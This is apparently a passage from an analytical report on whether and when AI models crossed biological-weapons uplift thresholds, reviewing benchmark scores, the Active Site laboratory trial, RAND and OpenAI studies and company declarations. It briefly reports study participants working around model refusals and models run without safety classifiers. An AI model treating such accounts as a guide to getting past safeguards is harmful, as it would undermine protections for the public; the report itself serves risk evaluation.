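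Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A developer that tests only the model may therefore overestimate what a typical novice would get from it, although a novice who learned when to trust the model could match its score.

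When novices with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they averaged about 45% accuracy (the internet-only group averaged about 35%). A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but in a laboratory the same overconfidence could lead a would-be attacker to spend weeks on an experiment that could never have worked.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from software that searched participants' written comments for complaints. The same software detected model refusals in the comments of 22% of participants who worked without a model. Many of the questions were also about standard methods, which companies have good reasons not to block.

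Novices with the models of mid-2025 did much better on hard written questions than novices with the internet, which largely settles whether the models help with such questions. The experiment is less useful for finding when that help began. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro alone handled a third of all messages. Most of the measured help therefore came from models that neither 2025 declaration covered. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with models from 2023 or 2024, so the gain could have appeared well before the experiment. They called whether the gain carries over from digital tasks to physical laboratories an "urgent open question". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of a laboratory trial, likewise warns that strong written scores may overestimate how much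 models help with physical experiments.

### When every model beats the experts

A test can show when ability changed only while some models fail it and others pass. A SecureBio researcher called many biological tests "pretty much saturated" in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. For some tests, this means scores are close to the maximum. OpenAI's deep research scored 90% on the biology questions of WMDP in February 2025, and the company's previous models had already scored 86%.

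Recent models all beat the average expert on the VCT but still get many questions wrong, so the test is saturated only in Anthropic's sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next flagship model, tested two months later.

The date when AI models passed the VCT depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from February 2024, fifteen months before Anthropic's declaration. The first to beat every virologist who took the test was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came well after both companies' declarations, and GPT-5.5 became the second in April 2026. Nobody has shown that either threshold marks the point at which a novice could make a weapon.

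Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. In SecureBio's comparisons, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the human pathogen test but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as failures would make Claude Opus 4 look like one of the weakest models instead of one of the strongest.

Developers have responded by writing harder tests. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down 52 protocols they had used, altering any that came from a publication, and to add three questions to each about realistic mistakes. Models can't find these protocols online, so the scores should show differences that older tests miss. To determine when models became able to give novices meaningful help, a developer would have to run such a test on the models of 2024 and 2025 as well. It would also first have to know what score corresponds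 to that level of help, which making the questions harder does not establish.

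## What happened when novices used mid-2025 models in a laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting some of the tasks involved in making a virus. About half of them could use AI models, including Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the group with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

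The research non-profit Active Site tested this in the largest published laboratory trial of its kind and reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial began on 26 June 2025, five weeks after Anthropic's declaration and three weeks before OpenAI's, so it is the most direct evidence of how much the models of that time could help a novice with laboratory work.

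### How the trial worked

The participants were adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before being assigned to groups. The trial then ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. They had agreed not to study the techniques at home. They could read online forums but not post questions.

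The researchers chose five harmless tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence:

- **Pipetting:** measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture:** keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- **Molecular cloning:** assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA.
- **Virus production:** using cells to make adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot multiply by itself.
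- **RNA quantification:** measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed cell culture, cloning and virus production, the three tasks in the core sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. They had to work out a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed.

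For safety, the researchers kept the tasks separate. For example, they supplied the DNA for virus production so nobody used plasmids they had assembled. Completing the core sequence therefore meant succeeding at three separate exercises, which is easier than completing one continuous project.

Anthropic helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and staff from several AI companies advised on the design. A company might prefer a reassuring result, but the researchers took strong precautions against bias. They registered the main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. After the trial, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production because they had given participants too little DNA to meet the original one, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.

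### Which models did the participants use?

At the start, participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The researchers' list of models does not include ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released during the trial. The results are therefore more relevant to Anthropic's declaration than to OpenAI's, but o3 had performed about as well as ChatGPT agent on most of OpenAI's biological tests.

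The evidence is indirect even for Claude Opus 4, because the trial measured what participants gained from having Claude, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's models all available. Claude models produced only about 26% of the AI text participants received, compared with 33% for Gemini 2.5 and 42% for OpenAI's models. If Claude Opus 4 had been much more useful than the others, the combined result could have hidden the difference.

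The models ran without safety classifiers, so the filters that Anthropic had introduced for Claude Opus 4 did not block anyone's requests. The models could still refuse requests because of their training, but the tasks were harmless and therefore unlikely to trigger refusals.

### How many people succeeded?

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
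| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** | **0.759** |

The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. No P-value was below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the one for cell culture was close.

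The cell culture results are the best evidence that the models helped. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and usually needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution, because the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, and those who kept attending may have differed between the groups. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

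The result for the core sequence is much weaker evidence, because only nine people completed it. If two more participants with models had finished, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have appeared slightly helpful. The researchers had planned for far more completions, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

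Luck could have had a large effect on the results. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the fourteen also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine. The models could have helped people produce the virus without changing the main result, because too few of those people also succeeded at cloning.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps, such as requesting the right materials or growing one generation of cells. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this order gave an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped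 people get further.

Given more than eight weeks, a novice who had reached the later steps of an experiment would probably be more likely to finish it than one who never worked out which materials to request. But the trial ended before anyone could find out whether the extra progress would have led to more completions.

### What does the upper limit of 2.62 exclude?

Because there were so few completions, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks after the trial, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the observed core-sequence ratio also happens to end at 2.62, but it is a separate calculation.)

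A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, if the statistical model's assumptions are right. Here, there was an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all and about a 2.5% probability that they multiplied the chance of success by more than 2.62. The mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have tripled an average novice's chance of success at a typical task, but they could well have increased it by half, and a doubling is also within the interval.

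The limit also applies to the average novice. A few people who were unusually good at using the models could have benefited much more, and one such person could be enough for an attack.

Nor is it a limit on the benefit for a whole project. If a project had four independent steps and a model made success at each one 1.42 times as likely, the overall chance would rise about fourfold:

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 4.1

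In the trial, people who did well at one task often did well at another. The same statistical model gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers therefore found no sign that the benefits multiplied across tasks, but a longer project with different obstacles might have a different result.

Differences in percentage points support a firmer conclusion than ratios do. The success rate for the core sequence was 1.4 points lower with models, and the 95% confidence interval was from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore almost certainly did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks.

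These limits apply to people who already had a working laboratory. The researchers provided equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they chose a virus that is easier to make than influenza. They also restricted the participants' time and access to advice in ways that a real attacker could avoid. It is hard to know whether these differences would make the models' help more or less important.

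### Why can't this be compared with Anthropic's bar of 2.8?

Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable in its planning trial, where uplift was the ratio of average marks for written plans. Active Site's 2.62 is a ratio of success rates, so the fact that it is below 2.8 doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold.

These ratios can differ greatly even for the same people. Suppose plans written without a model score 40% on average and plans written with one score 60%, an uplift of 1.5. Suppose also that a plan must score 80% to work, and that one person in ten reaches that score without the model and four in ten reach it with the model. The ratio of successes is then 4.

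Every plan in Anthropic's trial contained critical failures, so Claude Opus 4 may have raised the plans' scores without increasing the number that would have worked.

Anthropic has not explained what success rate in a laboratory would correspond to an uplift of 2.8 in its planning trial. The laboratory trial therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 4 was above or below Anthropic's threshold.

### Why did the models not help more?

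Novices with models had been more than three times as accurate as novices with the internet on the written questions used by Zhang and colleagues. The benefit in the laboratory was much smaller, possibly because the novices lacked manual skill, did not know how to use the models, or got bad advice from them.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for techniques that are easier to show than to describe. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Participants with models also became less convinced over time that the models were helping them, while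 people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

Bad advice was a particular problem in molecular cloning, the only task at which fewer people succeeded with models than without them. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the trial's original data, 56 participants with models requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them made both plasmids. This suggested that most people failed because of the hands-on work.

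In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* From the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, they found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original data.

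The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. Still, the reanalysis suggests that the trial's result may become outdated sooner, because a new model can stop recommending the wrong DNA fragments even though it can't improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better.

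In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had already challenged the idea that inexperience offers much protection. They divide tacit knowledge into skills of very different difficulty, and think a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks but would take years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. As evidence that basic skills are within reach, they point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms. They also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills.

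The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only 12% of that group produced the virus, even with the DNA supplied and 156 hours to learn. Basic skills may be easy to learn but hard to combine. Competition entrants also usually have teachers and teammates, whereas the trial's participants worked alone.

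### Two smaller laboratory trials

In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all eight participants did so well that a model could make little difference. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had a similar problem. The researchers asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and the other five used only the internet. The work took about three days, and each person could make two attempts.

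| Result | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all steps at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with the model did better in every row, but the final difference is one person. Even the larger difference at the first attempt would arise by chance about one time in four if the model had no effect. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues said the results were consistent with the model having helped, but did not claim to have shown that it did.

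Observations of the participants were more informative than their scores. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers talked to ChatGPT and showed it their work on video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that a good test should be so difficult that almost nobody can pass it without AI. But Active Site's trial shows that if almost nobody passes with AI either, even 153 participants are too few to measure a moderate benefit. The most informative tasks are probably those that some people can complete without help but many cannot, such as cell culture.

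### What had forecasters expected?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their predictions for the core sequence with the actual results.

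| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists were the least accurate group, although the comparison is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner.

The median forecasts imply that the models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, or multiply it by 2.25. The trial is strong evidence against a 15-point gain, which is far outside the confidence interval. It is much weaker evidence against a 2.25-fold increase, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they might have been roughly right about how much the models would multiply the success rate.

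The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After 65 of them learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count 26 who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, though they also write that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates.

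This revision is small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, which is 200 times as high. Seeing the results and one another's forecasts brought their estimates closer together.

The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and only 5% without. They thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on things that the trial did not test. But they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

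### Is the result reassuring?

The trial offers some reassurance about the models available in the summer of 2025. People who closely matched Anthropic's description of a novice had access to Claude Opus 4 without its filters in an equipped laboratory, and very few of them could complete even a harmless version of the work. The researchers would have noticed if a model had turned ordinary science students into capable virologists.

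That is weaker than a finding that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic never specified how much help counts as "significant", so a ratio of 1.42 may or may not qualify. The threshold also covers obtaining and using a weapon, which the trial did not test. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as giving some confidence that the models did not have a large effect, which seems about right.

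The result may also have become outdated quickly. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, called it a "mid-2025 snapshot" in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He counted four new leading models released while the trial was running. Companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it, but this trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. He proposed separate laboratory trials about twice a year, which could show whether results from the quicker written tests predict how much models help in practice.

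The trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thought finding people able to run such trials was harder than funding the trials.

Righetti also warned that the trial might underestimate what people could do with the same models outside it. Many participants were still learning to use AI, and other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The help a model can provide may therefore grow after its release, which makes it still harder to give a single onset date.

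Like Anthropic and OpenAI, he did not think that companies should wait for such evidence before adding safeguards, because filters take months to develop.

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future studies with more advanced models could find. Their evidence that newer models give better advice is a good reason to expect a larger benefit, but the trial of mid-2025 models showed that good answers are an unreliable predictor of laboratory success.

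### Should the trials have used trained people instead?

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out good advice. If such a person lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge, a model might supply them long before it could guide a beginner through the whole process, and trials with novices would then detect the danger late.

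Past attacks give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that an experienced US Army scientist had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The specialists who examined ChatGPT agent for OpenAI also thought it would be especially useful to people who already had laboratory experience.

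One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. A country of 100 million people, 100,000 of them trained biologists, would have about 100 such people, with about a 10% chance that any of them was a biologist. A small increase in what novices can do might therefore matter more than a large increase in what biologists can do. This calculation assumes that training and intent are unrelated, which may be wrong, since people planning an attack might seek training or recruit someone who has it.

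In the trial's cell culture work, participants with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more from the models. But nearly all participants had very little experience, so this result provides almost no evidence about trained biologists. All three laboratory trials recruited novices, and the later company trials with experts tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

The date when models began to give significant help also depends on whom researchers study. If that date were 2024 for graduate students and 2027 for complete beginners, a declaration in 2025 would be late for the students and early for the beginners.

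In a piece published by METR, Righetti called for researchers to begin pilot studies with experts, although he expected these to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and their skills vary so widely that two randomly chosen groups could differ before one of them used AI. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each scientist complete one task with a model and a similar task without it. Success would still be difficult to define, because an expert trial would need to test original research as well as known procedures. The work itself could also create dangerous knowledge.

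## Could the thresholds have been crossed before the declarations?

Both companies allowed for the possibility that their new models were still below the threshold. But if a company's tests could not show whether a new model had crossed it, they might also have missed an earlier model that had. Four dates are easy to confuse here:

- when a model first had the dangerous ability, possibly before its release
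- when the developer's tests could no longer exclude that ability
- when the developer announced this, which is the date of the declaration
- when the ability reached the public

Only the dates of the declarations are certain. The onset date is closest to when the ability became publicly available, because outside attackers get no help from a model that only its developer can use.

### A worked example

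Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its ability reaches 100 on some scale, ability grows by 5 points a month, and a test score can be up to 20 points too high or too low. (These numbers are imaginary.) The developer can rule out the danger only while the score is below 80, because a model that scores 80 could have a true ability of 100. The developer can be sure the model is dangerous only when the score reaches 120.

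If the scores match the true ability, they reach 80 four months before the crossing and 120 four months after it. A developer that adds safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out the danger will add them four months before the crossing and have proof eight months later. Slower progress makes this uncertain period longer. It would last 20 months if ability grew by only 2 points a month.

Tests can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which moves both dates:

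| Scores compared with true ability | Ruling out fails | Ruling in succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 4 months before the crossing | 4 months after |
| 10 points too low | 2 months before | 6 months after |
| 30 points too high | 10 months before | 2 months before |
| 30 points too low | 2 months after | 10 months after |

If the scores were 30 points too high, the developer would think it had proof two months before the model was dangerous, and if they were 30 points too low, it would keep ruling out the danger for two months after the model crossed the threshold. Both mistakes happen because the error is larger than the developer's 20-point margin. A model can therefore cross the threshold before the tests raise any doubt, but only if they understate its ability by more than that margin. Neither company has published the figures needed for this calculation on its own models.

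The example also works only if a higher score means greater danger. If the scores depend on something else, such as skill at answering exam questions, the crossing could come years before or after they reach 80. The date of the declaration would then be no evidence of when the danger began. Ho and Berg raised this possibility when they asked whether the companies' tests measure the risk at all.

### Did the models of 2023 help?

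The research organisation RAND ran one of the first controlled trials, using two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks to write their plans, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet. The other eight also had one of the models, four teams with each. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for how well they might work.

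Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. The P-value was 0.64, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The individual team scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The models might have improved the plans slightly, but they are unlikely to have made them workable, since a satisfactory plan needed at least 7 points and no team scored near that.

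That conclusion applies to the models with their safeguards on. The first model refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to ordinary web searches. The second refused less often, but its users still lost time getting around refusals and checking its answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what the same models could have done without refusals.

The RAND study is also weak evidence about novices, because RAND tried to give each of the 12 teams a member with relevant biology experience. Two extra teams had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15 teams. Both teams had a model, and no similar team worked without one, so nobody can tell whether the model helped them. A third extra team, skilled at getting around refusals, produced the highest-scoring plan, but apparently by reading scientific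 papers.

Mouton and colleagues pointed out that they had not measured how far the models were from being able to help. Their result could have been the same whether the models were just short of a threshold or far below it.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, which OpenAI ran with GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10.

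| | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version without refusals | Ordinary version |
| Average gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Average gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also warned that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm, and that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

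The students were the closest to the novices in OpenAI's later High threshold, but only their model could refuse requests. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists' conversations. The safeguards may therefore account for some of the difference between the two groups' gains. GPT-4 also had no web browsing or other tools in the study.

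These two trials are reasonable evidence that the models the public could use in 2023 gave little help with planning an attack. They are weaker evidence about what those models could have done without safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic presented its own planning trial as an update to RAND's result and attributed the difference to better models. But Anthropic had also removed its models' safeguards, while RAND's teams had to work around the safeguards on theirs. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of refusals, researchers would have to give comparable groups the models of 2023 and 2025, both without safeguards.

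### What did the companies say in early 2025?

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and concluded that it was still sufficiently far below the threshold. But it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It had used six kinds of biological test, and by its own standards only three of them still supported ruling out the danger:

| Test | Result for Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Did it help rule out the danger? |
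|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of about 2.1 | Yes, because it was below 2.8 |
| Questioning by specialists | Critical errors remained | Yes, in the specialists' judgement |
| Knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Yes, because it was below 27 |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | No, because it was between 50% and 80% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the human baseline | No |
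| LAB-Bench | Slightly better than the previous model | No, because Anthropic no longer considered the test valid for this |

Anthropic's tests therefore stopped ruling out the danger at different times. Half had stopped by February, and Anthropic relied on the others until May. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did about as well as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the planning trial, the virology questions and the knowledge questions. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 was close to the threshold, the older model may have been nearly as close, seven months before the declaration.

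The uplift ratio from the planning trial was also imprecise. Participants from outside Anthropic averaged 24% ± 9% without the model and 50% ± 21% with it. If those margins give the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.7. One Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The scoring guide also mattered. Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's uplift as about 2.1 in February but as 1.53 in May, after Deloitte had updated its guide. If the new guide lowered Claude Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the model would have scored about 3.5 under the old one, well above the bar of 2.8, instead of 2.53. Nothing shows that the proportion would have been the same, but a change in scoring could evidently have moved a model across the bar.

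OpenAI also gave a warning in February 2025, in the system card for deep research, its tool for long web searches. OpenAI rated the tool a Medium biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It added that several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and it expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". In April, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High and repeated this forecast almost word for word.

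These statements are weak evidence of how close the models were to the threshold. OpenAI's description of its models did not change between February and April, even though it wrote that their abilities were increasing rapidly. The threshold may have been too vague for staff to notice the progress, or the warning in February may have been premature. OpenAI's argument in July about small improvements also implies that a model could have crossed the threshold in the meantime without a clear change in its scores.

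OpenAI called its test results "a lower bound" on what its models could do, because better prompts, further training or longer attempts might reveal abilities that its testers had missed. In the worked example, the scores would then be too low, and a model could cross the threshold sooner than they suggested. But even if the tests understated a model's knowledge, they could still overstate its practical help in a laboratory.

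### Models inside the companies

A developer has a working model before the public does, and its employees may use versions without the usual safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of deep research that it never put in a product and that lacked the public version's additional safety training. In the GPT-4 study, biologists could use the research version of the model only at a secure site, where staff watched their screens and took away their phones.

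If such a model was past the threshold, the ability existed before the launch, but only a small and mostly vetted group could use it. The main dangers in that period were misuse by a dishonest insider and theft of the model. Anthropic recognised this in its policy by promising not to train or release dangerous models without adequate protection. Neither company has published when an internal model first reached a given biological ability, so outsiders cannot tell how long the ability existed before release.

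An unreleased model's abilities can also reach the public through another product. Deep research used an early version of o3, so people could use some of that model's abilities in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released o3 itself. Safeguards can also keep the public from using abilities that a model has. In one of OpenAI's tests, the versions of o3 that it was preparing for release refused every question about operational planning, although a version without refusals could answer such questions.

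### The case that models crossed in 2024

Some researchers thought the companies had acted too late. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first version of the paper came out on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's declaration, and RAND published the final version in December 2025.

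Meta made Llama 3.1 405B available for anyone to download in July 2024 and could not take back the copies people downloaded. If Brent and McKelvey are right about that model, the ability had been public for at least ten months when Anthropic made its declaration.

They argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian terrorist who managed complex chemical work while building a bomb. From this case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses, they worked out what a technical project needs and how much of it a model can put into words. They then questioned the three models about producing a dangerous virus and judged the guidance accurate.

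This is good evidence that the models had relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that they gave novices significant help. Brent is an experienced molecular biologist, and a novice might have got much less from the same models. The conversations also had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the models added to what a person could find online. OpenAI had reported in its GPT-4 study that detailed instructions and troubleshooting tips could be found with a quick internet search. The Norwegian terrorist had no language model when he carried out his attack in 2011, so his case suggests that a determined person can overcome a lack of training, but not that a model would have made much difference.

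The Active Site trial is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. Its participants had newer models than the three from 2024, but few completed the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey could reply that they were writing about motivated users, not paid volunteers. Their claim could still hold for a few unusually determined people, but the evidence is against it for the average novice.

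### The case that the danger was overstated

Other researchers thought the evidence justified less concern. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that current language models did not pose an immediate biological risk. It criticised a 2023 exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a pandemic. The organisers had concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had not compared the students with people who had only the internet.

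RAND and OpenAI had made that comparison and found no significant benefit. Anthropic had reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models, but Peppin and colleagues couldn't judge whether it was statistically significant because Anthropic gave too little detail. They also noticed that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in all three studies, so the results were not fully independent. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial, so the early reassuring results and the later worrying ones may have relied on the judgement of some of the same specialists.

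Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only one link in the chain of events that leads to an attack. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. They found no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages.

Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the 2023 exercise is convincing, but the trials they reviewed were too small and too affected by refusals to support a firm conclusion that models were harmless. They made no claim about future models and wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the risk.

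The argument about the whole chain is stronger, and the limited benefit in the Active Site trial later supported it. But it concerns the likelihood of a successful attack, while the companies' thresholds concern how much a model helps. A model could meet a broad reading of Anthropic's definition by giving novices significant help with one difficult stage, even if nearly all of them would fail at another. So Peppin and colleagues could be right that the risk was still low in 2024 even if a model had already crossed the threshold.

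OpenAI shifted between these two standards in its statements. Peppin and colleagues quote its conclusion that o1-preview and o1-mini, two models from September 2024, did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. By February 2025, OpenAI thought its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices. The newer models still could not replace hands-on skills, so OpenAI's conclusion changed partly because it shifted its emphasis from whether a model is enough for a novice to succeed to how much the model helps.

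An international panel of experts took a position between the two sides. In January 2025, before either declaration, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. The panel thought recent test results made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". In October, after both declarations, an update titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still said that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, and called the evidence "limited and contested".

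### How the baseline moves the date

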